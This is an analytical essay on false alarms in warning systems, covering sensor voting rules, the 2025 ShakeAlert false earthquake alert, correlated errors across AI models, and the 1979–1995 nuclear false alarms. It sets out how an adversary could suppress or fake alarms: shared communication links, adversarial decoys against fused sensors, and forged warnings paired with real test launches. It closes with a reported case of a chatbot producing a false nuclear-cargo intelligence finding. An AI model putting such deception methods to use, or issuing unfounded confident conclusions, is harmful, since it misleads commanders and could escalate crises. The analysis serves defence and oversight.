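Engineers describe confirmation requirements as voting rules, under which a system with *n* sensors raises an alarm if at least *k* of them do. An attacker has to falsify *k* sensors to cause a false alarm. The attacker has to silence *n* − *k* + 1 sensors to suppress a real alarm, because that leaves only *k* − 1 working.

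These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed set of sensors, each extra confirmation an operator requires means that an attacker must manipulate one more sensor to cause a false alarm, but one fewer to suppress a real alarm. The table compares three rules, using the same invented sensors and assuming that their natural errors are independent.

| Rule | Sensors to falsify for a false alarm | Sensors to silence for a suppressed alarm | Natural false-alarm rate | Real attacks missed by accident | Chance that an alarm is real |
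|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 | 91% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | about 1 in 33 million | about 1 in 3,400 | 77% |

Under a 2-of-2 rule, an adversary who wants to hide an attack only has to defeat the easier sensor. A 1-of-2 rule removes that weakness, but any single false reading sets off the alarm. If two of three sensors must agree, the adversary has to defeat two sensors to either hide an attack or cause a false alarm. This rule also misses far fewer real attacks by accident than the 2-of-2 rule.

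A system can be less protected than its number of sensors suggests. If two of three sensors send their data over the same link, an attacker who controls that link controls two votes, which is enough under the 2-of-3 rule. An attacker who controls only one sensor can hold it in a false alarm and wait for either of the others to raise a false alarm by accident. The chance of that is about 1 in 5,000 per assessment, and the chance of it happening at least once in 5,000 assessments is about 63%.

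Missile warning is less mechanical than these rules because officers can discuss a report that only one sensor supports. If a radar were silenced, an infrared warning would still reach them, but it could leave commanders with an unconfirmed report and little time. Fully automated systems act without this discussion.

### The false earthquake of 4 December 2025

ShakeAlert, the earthquake early-warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, provided an accidental example of several sensors being wrong together. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and other partners. Its software is fully automatic, but its core algorithms use conventional seismology rather than trained AI models.

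*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how ShakeAlert detects an earthquake. About 1,400 seismic stations send data to four processing centres. An algorithm called EPIC searches the data for P-waves, the first waves to arrive from an earthquake, and needs their arrival times from at least four stations to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude. Where stations are dense, the first alert usually goes out 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake begins. People need about 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, so there is little time for further checks.

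At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, the system warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, but there had been no earthquake. SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025) reported that millions of people in Northern California received the warning. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* reported that it reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away. ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that staff on round-the-clock watch checked the data after the alert went out and removed the event. USGS apologized on X at 8:45.

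Officials' explanations changed as they learned more. On the day of the false alert, KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reported that officials believed at least four stations had detected ground motion from an unknown source. A week later, Christie Rowe, director of Nevada's seismological laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had contributed. In Graff (2025), *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said this station had caused data transmission problems. She said the system should have discarded the bad data but did not.

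The fullest official account is USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January. It identifies five stations near the California–Nevada border whose data the processing centre misinterpreted as an earthquake:

- Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres were malfunctioning.
- One had a broken seismometer.
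- One, in an urban area, had picked up local noise. This is common at such stations, but the noise is rarely strong enough to cause concern.

USGS concluded that its software safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this case". It called the analysis preliminary and did not mention the power fault, so the link between that fault and the communications failure is based on the scientists' earlier statements. USGS also did not explain why the five false readings matched closely enough to look like one earthquake.

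The rule required four stations to agree but did not check whether their readings had a common cause. One communications fault produced three votes, and two unrelated problems produced two more, for a total of one more than required. If the software had treated stations that shared a communications route as a single vote, there would have been at most three votes and no alert. But the same restriction could delay or prevent warnings of real earthquakes in areas with few stations, where many of the nearest ones may share a route.

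The magnitude estimate can depend on even fewer stations. EPIC gives more weight to stations that have recorded a P-wave for longer, so one or two of the first four may have much more influence than the others. This change in weighting helps EPIC recognise large earthquakes quickly, but McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the estimate more sensitive to a station with an unusually large reading. It is not publicly known whether the change affected the false magnitude of 5.9.

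A further safeguard did not stop the alert from reaching the Bay Area. For the first 5 seconds, ShakeAlert limits alerts to within 100 kilometres of the estimated epicentre, so it has time to correct an early overestimate. In a real earthquake at Prattville, California, in 2023, the estimate fell from magnitude 6.4 to 5.5 during those 5 seconds, and Sacramento avoided an unnecessary alert. The Bay Area is nearly 300 kilometres from Dayton, so if the limit worked as designed, ShakeAlert had still not rejected the false earthquake when the 5 seconds ended. Extra time helps only if better data arrive or someone checks the existing data in a different way.

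ShakeAlert also uses around 950 satellite-positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved and send their data largely by separate routes from the seismic data. During the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in 2019, delays affected the seismic data but not the positioning data. But ShakeAlert starts using the positioning data only after the seismic stations have triggered an alert, and the data can change the magnitude estimate only if the seismic estimate is at least 6.0 and the positioning estimate is at least 7.0. The system therefore cannot use the positioning data to reject a false detection. Requiring these stations to confirm each detection would slow every alert and could block warnings of moderate earthquakes that move the ground too little for them to measure.

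Despite this failure, ShakeAlert's record is better than the hypothetical missile detector's. KQED quotes the system's partners as saying it had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and Lux told Graff that this was its first mistaken warning. Damaging earthquakes are rare in any one town, but moderate ones are common enough across the three states it covers that most alerts are real.

USGS said it was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, but no final report or confirmation of a completed fix appears to be public. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (McGuire, February 2026) still described version 3, in use since March 2024, as the live version. According to McGuire, it gives speed some priority over accurate shaking estimates within 100 kilometres of the epicentre.

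In March 2026, USGS's automated detection system reported several more nonexistent earthquakes in Northern California, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reported no loud phone alarms this time, as expected, since public alerts start at magnitude 4.5. The article gives no confirmed cause, so this may have been a different fault.

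Researchers are also testing an algorithm called APPLES for possible use in ShakeAlert. *APPLES-to-APPLES* describes a version that requires several cells on a map grid to confirm ground motion. The developers added this requirement mainly to reduce alerts for small earthquakes, not in response to the Nevada failure. It might prevent a false alert from a cluster of faulty stations in one cell, but stations in different cells can still share a communications link.

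### How AI can make separate sensors depend on each other

An attacker may not need a computer to create a common cause of sensor failure. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes an experiment with a 3D-printed object designed to escape detection by both a self-driving car's cameras and its LiDAR, a laser-based distance sensor. The attack worked more than 90% of the time across several types of object and several fusion algorithms, which combine the sensors' data. A survey, *Navigating Threats* (2024), describes another experimental object that also defeated radar. It used smooth metal to deflect the radar signal, a coloured patch to mislead the camera and reflective material to interfere with the LiDAR.

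These experiments show that sensors can fail together even when they rely on different physics, but their success rates do not apply to missile warning. A car's sensors examine the same nearby object at the same moment. A satellite detects a rocket plume soon after launch, while a radar measures the missile's body later and from a different place. A decoy would have to imitate the plume and then the body. Hiding a launch might be easier, because under a strict 2-of-2 rule, which requires both sensors to detect the missile, an attacker has to defeat only one.

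AI can remove some of this separation in software. Suppose an infrared detector and a radar detector each give a score from 0 to 10, and an alarm requires both scores to exceed 6. A fusion model might instead add the scores and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 12. If an attacker forces the infrared score to 10 while the radar score is only 3, the total of 13 triggers an alarm that the original rule would have rejected. Real fusion models are more complex than this invented example, but ordinary training does not guarantee that they will require evidence from both sensors before raising an alarm.

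Developers want fusion for the same reason: a strong score from one sensor can make up for a weak score from another. A real launch with an infrared score of 9 and a radar score of 5 would pass the combined threshold but fail the separate one. Richter and Tom point out that fusion can also reduce the effect of noise, keep a system working when one sensor fails and speed up detection. Dual phenomenology gives up some of these gains to get a second, distinct identification of the missile.

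Fusion can also lead officers to count the same evidence twice. If they receive an infrared alert and then a fused alert based largely on the same infrared data, they may treat the second as confirmation. This concern applies to the US plan to process satellite data, and later radar data, in the same FORGE software. Shared software can still produce separate assessments, so it does not by itself end dual phenomenology. But a programming error or poisoned component in a shared processing step could affect both assessments.

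Adding a second AI model helps only if the two fail on different inputs. Models trained on the same recordings may share a weakness, as the car-security detectors did. Products that look separate to the customer may also share one if the supplier used the same component in both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or underlying design, and when both were more accurate. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed in 97 percent of the cases where both were wrong. An operator who buys the two most accurate models available may therefore get less independent checking than expected.

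Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar designs and human-feedback training as possible causes. But any forecasters' errors would show some correlation, because nobody can predict every outcome. If two people each give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whether or not it happens.

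The format of a test can create misleading patterns too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether models tend to get questions that require the same knowledge right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. This is a reason to be careful about explaining such results by shared knowledge, but it does not contradict the finding that models share wrong answers, since Ali studied a different pattern. None of these studies tested missile or earthquake detectors, so they justify testing those detectors for common errors but not assuming a particular value of *β*.

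Checks are least independent when the same model both detects an event and confirms it. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, running it again adds no evidence, and the false-alarm rate stays at 1 in 10,000 instead of falling to 1 in 100 million, as it would with two independent checks. Confirming the event with a different program helps little if that program relies on the same falsified data, as the fixed check in the engine-maintenance experiment did.

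### What is known about China's safeguards

China has built large radars and infrared satellites that could confirm each other's warnings. The US Department of Defense assesses that these systems are meant to allow a counterstrike before an enemy's first nuclear strike detonates. Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* in April 2026, argue that China nevertheless probably lacks dual phenomenology (confirmation by two different kinds of sensor) as a safeguard. They think China prefers to reduce false alarms by technical means, including AI, rather than by political or procedural rules that would slow its response.

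They base part of their case on China's emphasis on speed. A Chinese military textbook from 2020 treats rapid response as essential and barely discusses false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike US military analysts, worried mainly about missed alarms. More recently, a senior official at a missile research academy was praised for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

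Researchers connected with the Chinese military have proposed systems that combine measurements from several sensors to identify ballistic missiles, and some Chinese analysts expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom fear that a combined result would make it hard to trace a warning back to individual sensors. Under time pressure, operators might then trust a high-confidence combined assessment without checking whether two types of sensor independently support it.

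Some evidence suggests that Beijing is cautious about automating nuclear retaliation. A writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to do it, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should remain in control of nuclear decisions. Richter and Tom consider automated retaliation unlikely. But human control would not replace dual phenomenology if the people in charge saw only one combined assessment.

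The evidence that China lacks the safeguard is indirect and fairly weak. Research papers describe what researchers want to build, not what the military has put into service, and some of the fusion studies date from 2017 and 2018. Rules for confirming a nuclear attack would probably be secret, so their absence from public journals is weak evidence that they don't exist. Richter and Tom say that high confidence is difficult and that fusion does not rule out a separate confirmation requirement. They would revise their view if they saw evidence that China used fused results only as advice, or that separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor. More discussion of false-alarm risks among political leaders would also suggest stronger safeguards, but they found few of these signs in Chinese military publications.

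## How officers recognised false missile warnings, 1979 to 1995

In 1979 and the first half of 1980, US officers held about seven conference calls a day to decide what their missile-warning system had picked up. None of the calls concerned an attack on the United States. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) gave the fullest public count of these calls in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after investigating two false alarms from June 1980.

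| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

A Missile Display Conference was a call between the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, an alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Most of these calls were about heat sources that resembled a missile's, or about sensors whose settings had just changed. About one in 26 concerned a possible threat to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people and started measures to protect US forces. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

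*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, lists a fifth Threat Assessment Conference, on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes the incident as contained before it reached that level.

The statistics also leave out most false messages that arose inside the computers and communications equipment. These accidents most resemble a forged message. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that they might happen two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

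### A falling rocket body, October 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre put William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, on a threat assessment call. One of three West Coast radars had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo he wrote that day, Odom described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

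The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included the defence secretary. He decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The first radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

NORAD's high confidence had some basis, since the radar had tracked a real object. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and that was also a decaying space object. A sensor can work correctly while the software or the crew misidentifies what it has detected. Similarly, someone reading an AI-generated alert has to know whether its confidence score refers to the measurement or to its interpretation.

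### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack accidentally entered NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as they would a real one. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference.

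Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed problems within a minute, because some sensors sent data directly to them as well as to NORAD. The satellites were working normally but had detected none of the launches shown on NORAD's display. The radars were also working, and they had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that the display showed on their way.

Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD assessed there was no attack eight minutes after the data appeared. The two figures may refer to different steps.

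Ten fighters still took off in response to the false warning, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. Accounts conflict about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019) wrote forty years later that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. He had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing to his own president within two weeks of the event.

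The cause is also less certain than many retellings suggest. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the familiar account that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive calls that account a distortion. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, a computer or both were at fault, and engineers could not reproduce the failure.

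### Two tests that went wrong, March 1980

Brown assured Carter that the same kind of accident could not happen again. NORAD had forbidden anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating the connection and warning everyone concerned. Test data still passed as real twice within the next four months.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, engineers were testing a West Coast radar that had not yet entered service. The first two simulations went as planned, but during the third, the radar's computer processed a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, which opened a Missile Display Conference about a minute after the simulation began. Officers immediately recognised the error.

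The next day, NORAD and other command posts were testing the satellite system when an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real data. According to a Pentagon memo, the mistake was due to an incorrect order from Colorado rather than to the operator. NORAD opened a conference four minutes after the order.

No forces reacted in either case. On 6 March the participants had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights marked the test, and a voice line already connected everyone. The new rules had failed to keep test data out of the live system, but they ensured that people knew where the data came from. An adversary who planted a false attack would give no such notice. A scheduled test could also help an adversary hide a real attack, because officers might attribute the first signs of it to the test.

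### The failed chip of June 1980

The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when for six seconds SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles and the one at the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. Pavel Podvig compared the declassified accounts and found several contradictions. The timeline follows his reconstruction, published by his research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), and counts from the first false display at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

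| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 4 | The crews apparently receive the order to stop the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
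| 14 | The Pentagon opens a Missile Display Conference, and its display then shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon moves up to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, followed by SAC's alert |

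Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The reasons they gave were that the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

The officers were right about the data, but the alarm continued for half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference after NORAD had already dismissed the warning. Hart and Goldwater say this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous. Under Pacific Command's procedures, the conference was a reason to launch the command aircraft, which then stayed in the air for several hours. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), the national security adviser, forwarded to the Pentagon, the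 president's own command aircraft also taxied into position for take-off, where a watch officer stopped it because the missiles had disappeared from his display.

NORAD's staff had difficulty explaining the alarm because it did not appear on their own display. Their computers sent a constant stream of messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the device that prepared them replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's display received its data by another route and stayed correct throughout.

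Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain the 9,000 missiles shown on 28 May or the 6 shown a few days later. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

After the alarm of 3 June, technicians added a program to recognise the error and stop it from spreading. NORAD then returned its computers to their earlier configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The error reappeared on 6 June, and the new program did not catch it in time. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that 2,000 missiles had appeared on SAC's display, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 in Maryland.

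The response was faster on 6 June. NORAD formally denied the warning three and a half minutes after the first display, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June, according to its chronology in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*. The command posts had opened a permanent voice line after the first incident, and officers already knew about the fault, but it is hard to say which helped more. SAC still sent its crews to start their engines again, two minutes after the display appeared. It ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display and 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended the conference.

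NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It later changed the format of the line checks, added a check of each message against the original data, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC's duty officers had been required to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under new instructions, they had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors first, under most conditions. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* later found that, despite these changes, false events "have not stopped".

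One of these alarms almost reached the president. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's national security staff, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection dates the incident to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour and the jump in numbers fit the June date better.

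### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched missiles. The satellites reported five in all, according to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), and the system gave the alert its highest confidence level. They had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile plumes. Petrov reported the alert to his superiors as a malfunction rather than an attack.

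This was an accident at the sensor, so the raw data and the computer's conclusion came from the same misleading light. Petrov had other reasons to doubt the warning. Five missiles made little sense as the start of a nuclear war. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he also knew the system unusually well because he spent most of his time improving its software. The Soviet Union had put the satellites into service in late 1982, before they were fully ready.

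Accounts differ about the role of the ground radars. Physics Today lists the fact that they had detected nothing among the reasons to doubt the warning, but notes that they would have detected missiles only minutes later. If Petrov decided at once, the radars could only have confirmed his decision afterwards.

Accounts differ more over what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Nazir and Imtiaz consider Soviet retaliation almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig is much more sceptical. In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he warned that the popular story may not be quite correct, although he did not claim to know what happened. Petrov was one officer near the start of the warning chain, and his superiors could have waited for radar data or asked their own questions.

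The case therefore shows that an informed officer doubted a high-confidence alarm during a tense period, but it is weaker evidence that he alone prevented a war. No Soviet records as detailed as the American documents from 1980 appear to be public.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, which resembled a US missile launched from a submarine.

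The warning went higher up the chain of command than any of the American ones. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal linking the president to his commanders. Russian officers tracked the rocket for several minutes and concluded that it was not heading for Russia.

The radar had detected a real rocket, so there was no malfunction. A lone missile was also harder to dismiss than Petrov's five, because a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode was. The public evidence is mostly officials' statements and later accounts, which do not establish whether Yeltsin faced a decision about launching or merely joined a precautionary call.

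### How the same checks would fare against a deliberate false alarm

As far as is publicly known, none of these incidents was an attack. But the records show what evidence officers used to reject each alarm, and therefore what an adversary would have to falsify.

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers' most effective check was to compare the summary display with the sensors' own data. Both faults were outside the sensors, so the original measurements were still correct. The same comparison should expose an intruder who forges only the final message, but it would not expose a decoy that causes a false detection by the satellite itself, as sunlight did in 1983.

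The comparison was also incomplete because only the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four command posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles apparently detected by the long-range radars, its officers could not look at those radars' data and could only check the satellites or ask NORAD. If AI combines the sensor data before anyone sees them, every command post could be unable to check the original data for any type of missile.

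An adversary could also give the sensors a real launch to detect. The Soviet launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If a country launched a test missile while forging a much larger attack on the display, officers who checked the raw data would find a real launch. They would have to notice that the numbers did not match, instead of finding no launch at all.

Telephone calls gave officers another source of information. Wright says that staff at radar sites told the warning centre in November 1979 that they saw no attack. A call can expose a forged message if it reaches someone who has seen the original data and the adversary has not compromised the line. It is less useful if that person depends on the same software. Podvig asks readers to imagine the random numbers of June 1980 replaced by an assessment from a sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD might not establish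 whether the warning was real if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

Nazir and Imtiaz make a similar point about Petrov, who could doubt his computer because he understood how it might fail. An official who is told that a launch is "94 percent probable" has less basis for doubting it if nobody can reconstruct the model's reasoning.

Officers could not have relied on an implausible pattern to expose a deliberate false alarm. In June 1980 the missile counts changed at random and differed between command posts, mistakes an adversary would avoid. The accident of November 1979 came close to testing this, because it put a professionally designed attack scenario on the live displays. Wright describes it as having the unmistakable signature of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. NORAD's staff recognised the alarm as false from the missing sensor data,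 not from the pattern.

Relying too much on plausibility could also help an adversary hide an attack. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if someone had first introduced "stray and erroneous data" into the system. Brown had a related worry and promised Carter that he would not let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning.

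Political judgement helped officers recognise the false warning in November 1979. Wright argues that they were sceptical from the start because tensions were relatively low. That timing was luck, and an adversary manipulating a warning system could wait for a crisis, when a real attack is more likely.

A perfect imitation would leave them with little else to go on. Suppose a staged alarm looks exactly like a real one to everyone in the warning chain, and ignore accidental alarms. If *a* is the chance of a real attack that day and *s* is the chance of a staged alarm, then:

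chance that the alarm is real = *a* / (*a* + *s*)

The formula no longer includes the detector's error rates. If a real attack and a staged alarm each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, an invented figure, the alarm is as likely to be real as staged. Nobody has a record from which to estimate *s*, the chance of a staged alarm. To tell the two apart, officers would need some kind of evidence that the adversary had failed to imitate.

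Waiting can show that a warning is false. On 3 October 1979 the predicted time of impact passed without one, and in 1995 the rocket's path became clear after several minutes. Faking a missile's whole flight for several different sensors is difficult, and faking its arrival is impossible. But a country that waits for the predicted impact gives up the option of launching before the warheads land. An adversary who wants a hasty response could simulate a submarine attack from close by, which would leave the least time to check the warning.

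The remaining safeguard was to begin with reversible steps. This would offer some protection even against a perfect deception, because officers did not have to recognise the alarm as false. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained that the United States no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. Instead, crews had to prepare for take-off at any warning, however unlikely, so that an attack would not destroy the aircraft on the ground. SAC could shut the engines down again, as it did in June.

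Even reversible steps can provoke a response. Until SAC changed its instructions, anyone able to put false missiles on its display could have made its bomber crews start their engines. Soviet intelligence might have noticed, and the Soviet Union might have begun preparations of its own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, an unnamed defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

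Soviet leaders worried about American false alarms. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter after the November incident that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the United States could hardly blame Moscow for being concerned. An adversary might be able to worsen a crisis just by provoking visible precautions on one side, without persuading anyone that an attack had begun.

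### Whether design or luck stopped the alarms

Officials concluded that the system had worked. After the November alarm, Brzezinski told Carter that Brown believed events had vindicated the system, because people had contained and corrected the errors. In June 1980, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action "based on ambiguous computer information". Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. They reasoned that starting bomber engines is far short of sending bombers to attack, and that senior civilian and military leaders control every further step.

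Nancy Leveson, a specialist in the safety of complex systems, takes a similar view of the engineering in a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology. She credits the absence of losses mostly to a very conservative approach to design, and therefore urges the military not to adopt fashionable but untrustworthy techniques in future nuclear command systems.

The political scientist Scott Sagan rejects the officials' optimism. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses formerly classified archives to describe close calls with US nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a period of serious tension. He treats the incidents as "normal accidents", which complex systems produce through unexpected interactions between their parts.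 He also argues that officials avoided learning from them by blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual.

Engineers designed the constant line checks to make communications more reliable, but those messages carried the false attack warning of June 1980. The Pentagon held a conference to calm everyone down, which led to an aircraft taking off. NORAD then tried to find the fault by recreating it on equipment that was still connected to SAC, and SAC crews started their engines again.

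The lack of a separate computer for testing software also contributed to the November alarm. NORAD had already asked for one, but the request failed for lack of funds. GAO reports that the government built a separate test facility after the alarm for $16 million. GAO described the risk more strongly than the senators had, writing that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis".

Brown's memos support part of each argument. The direct sensor feeds were a deliberate part of the design and worked as intended. But in November 1979 he told Carter that the possibility of a similar accident had been eliminated, and the tests of March 1980 soon showed otherwise. In June he wrote that he considered the situation "very serious" and that the latest failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though he still trusted the people who checked them.

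Podvig is less confident in the officers and concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers at Strategic Air Command had access to sensor data that contradicted their display, but their procedures required them to act on the display anyway. He suspects that the assumption behind the procedures, that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, also influenced their judgement.

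There have been too few alarms to settle the dispute statistically. Even if each of the four Threat Assessment Conferences had carried an intolerable 1 in 10 risk of ending in a nuclear launch, there would still have been a 66% chance that none of them did. The 147 conferences about possible threats are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If each had carried a 1 in 100 risk, the chance of getting through all of them without a launch would have been about 23%. These risks are invented for illustration. Officials can reasonably reply that their confidence came from the number of separate steps needed for a launch, not from the count of past alarms.

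That reply is strongest for the kind of alarm they faced. Brown's assurance concerned *ambiguous* information, and in every American case the ambiguity soon became obvious. The later steps depended on senior leaders refusing to act on such information. Someone faking an alarm would try to remove the ambiguity, and those leaders might then have no reason to refuse.

The record also includes only false alarms that were stopped, because one that led to nuclear war would probably have left nobody to investigate it. The surviving cases therefore make any set of checks look successful. Secrecy has kept other cases out of the record. The Archive's researchers learned of the 28 May incident only through a declassified memo, more than two decades later, and most Soviet false alarms may still be unknown.

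## How a false AI-written report can reach commanders

In the false warnings of 1979 to 1995, officers saw missile counts and tracks, which they could compare with sensor data. Commanders also receive warnings as written intelligence reports, and analysts now use language models to research and write some of these reports. A reader sees the conclusion but may have no quick way to check the evidence behind it. In spring 2026, a false report of this kind nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

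### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN revealed that a false AI-written intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. They described an accident, and nobody has reported that an adversary caused the error.

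Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarise the sequence that CNN's sources described:

1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components.
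3. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
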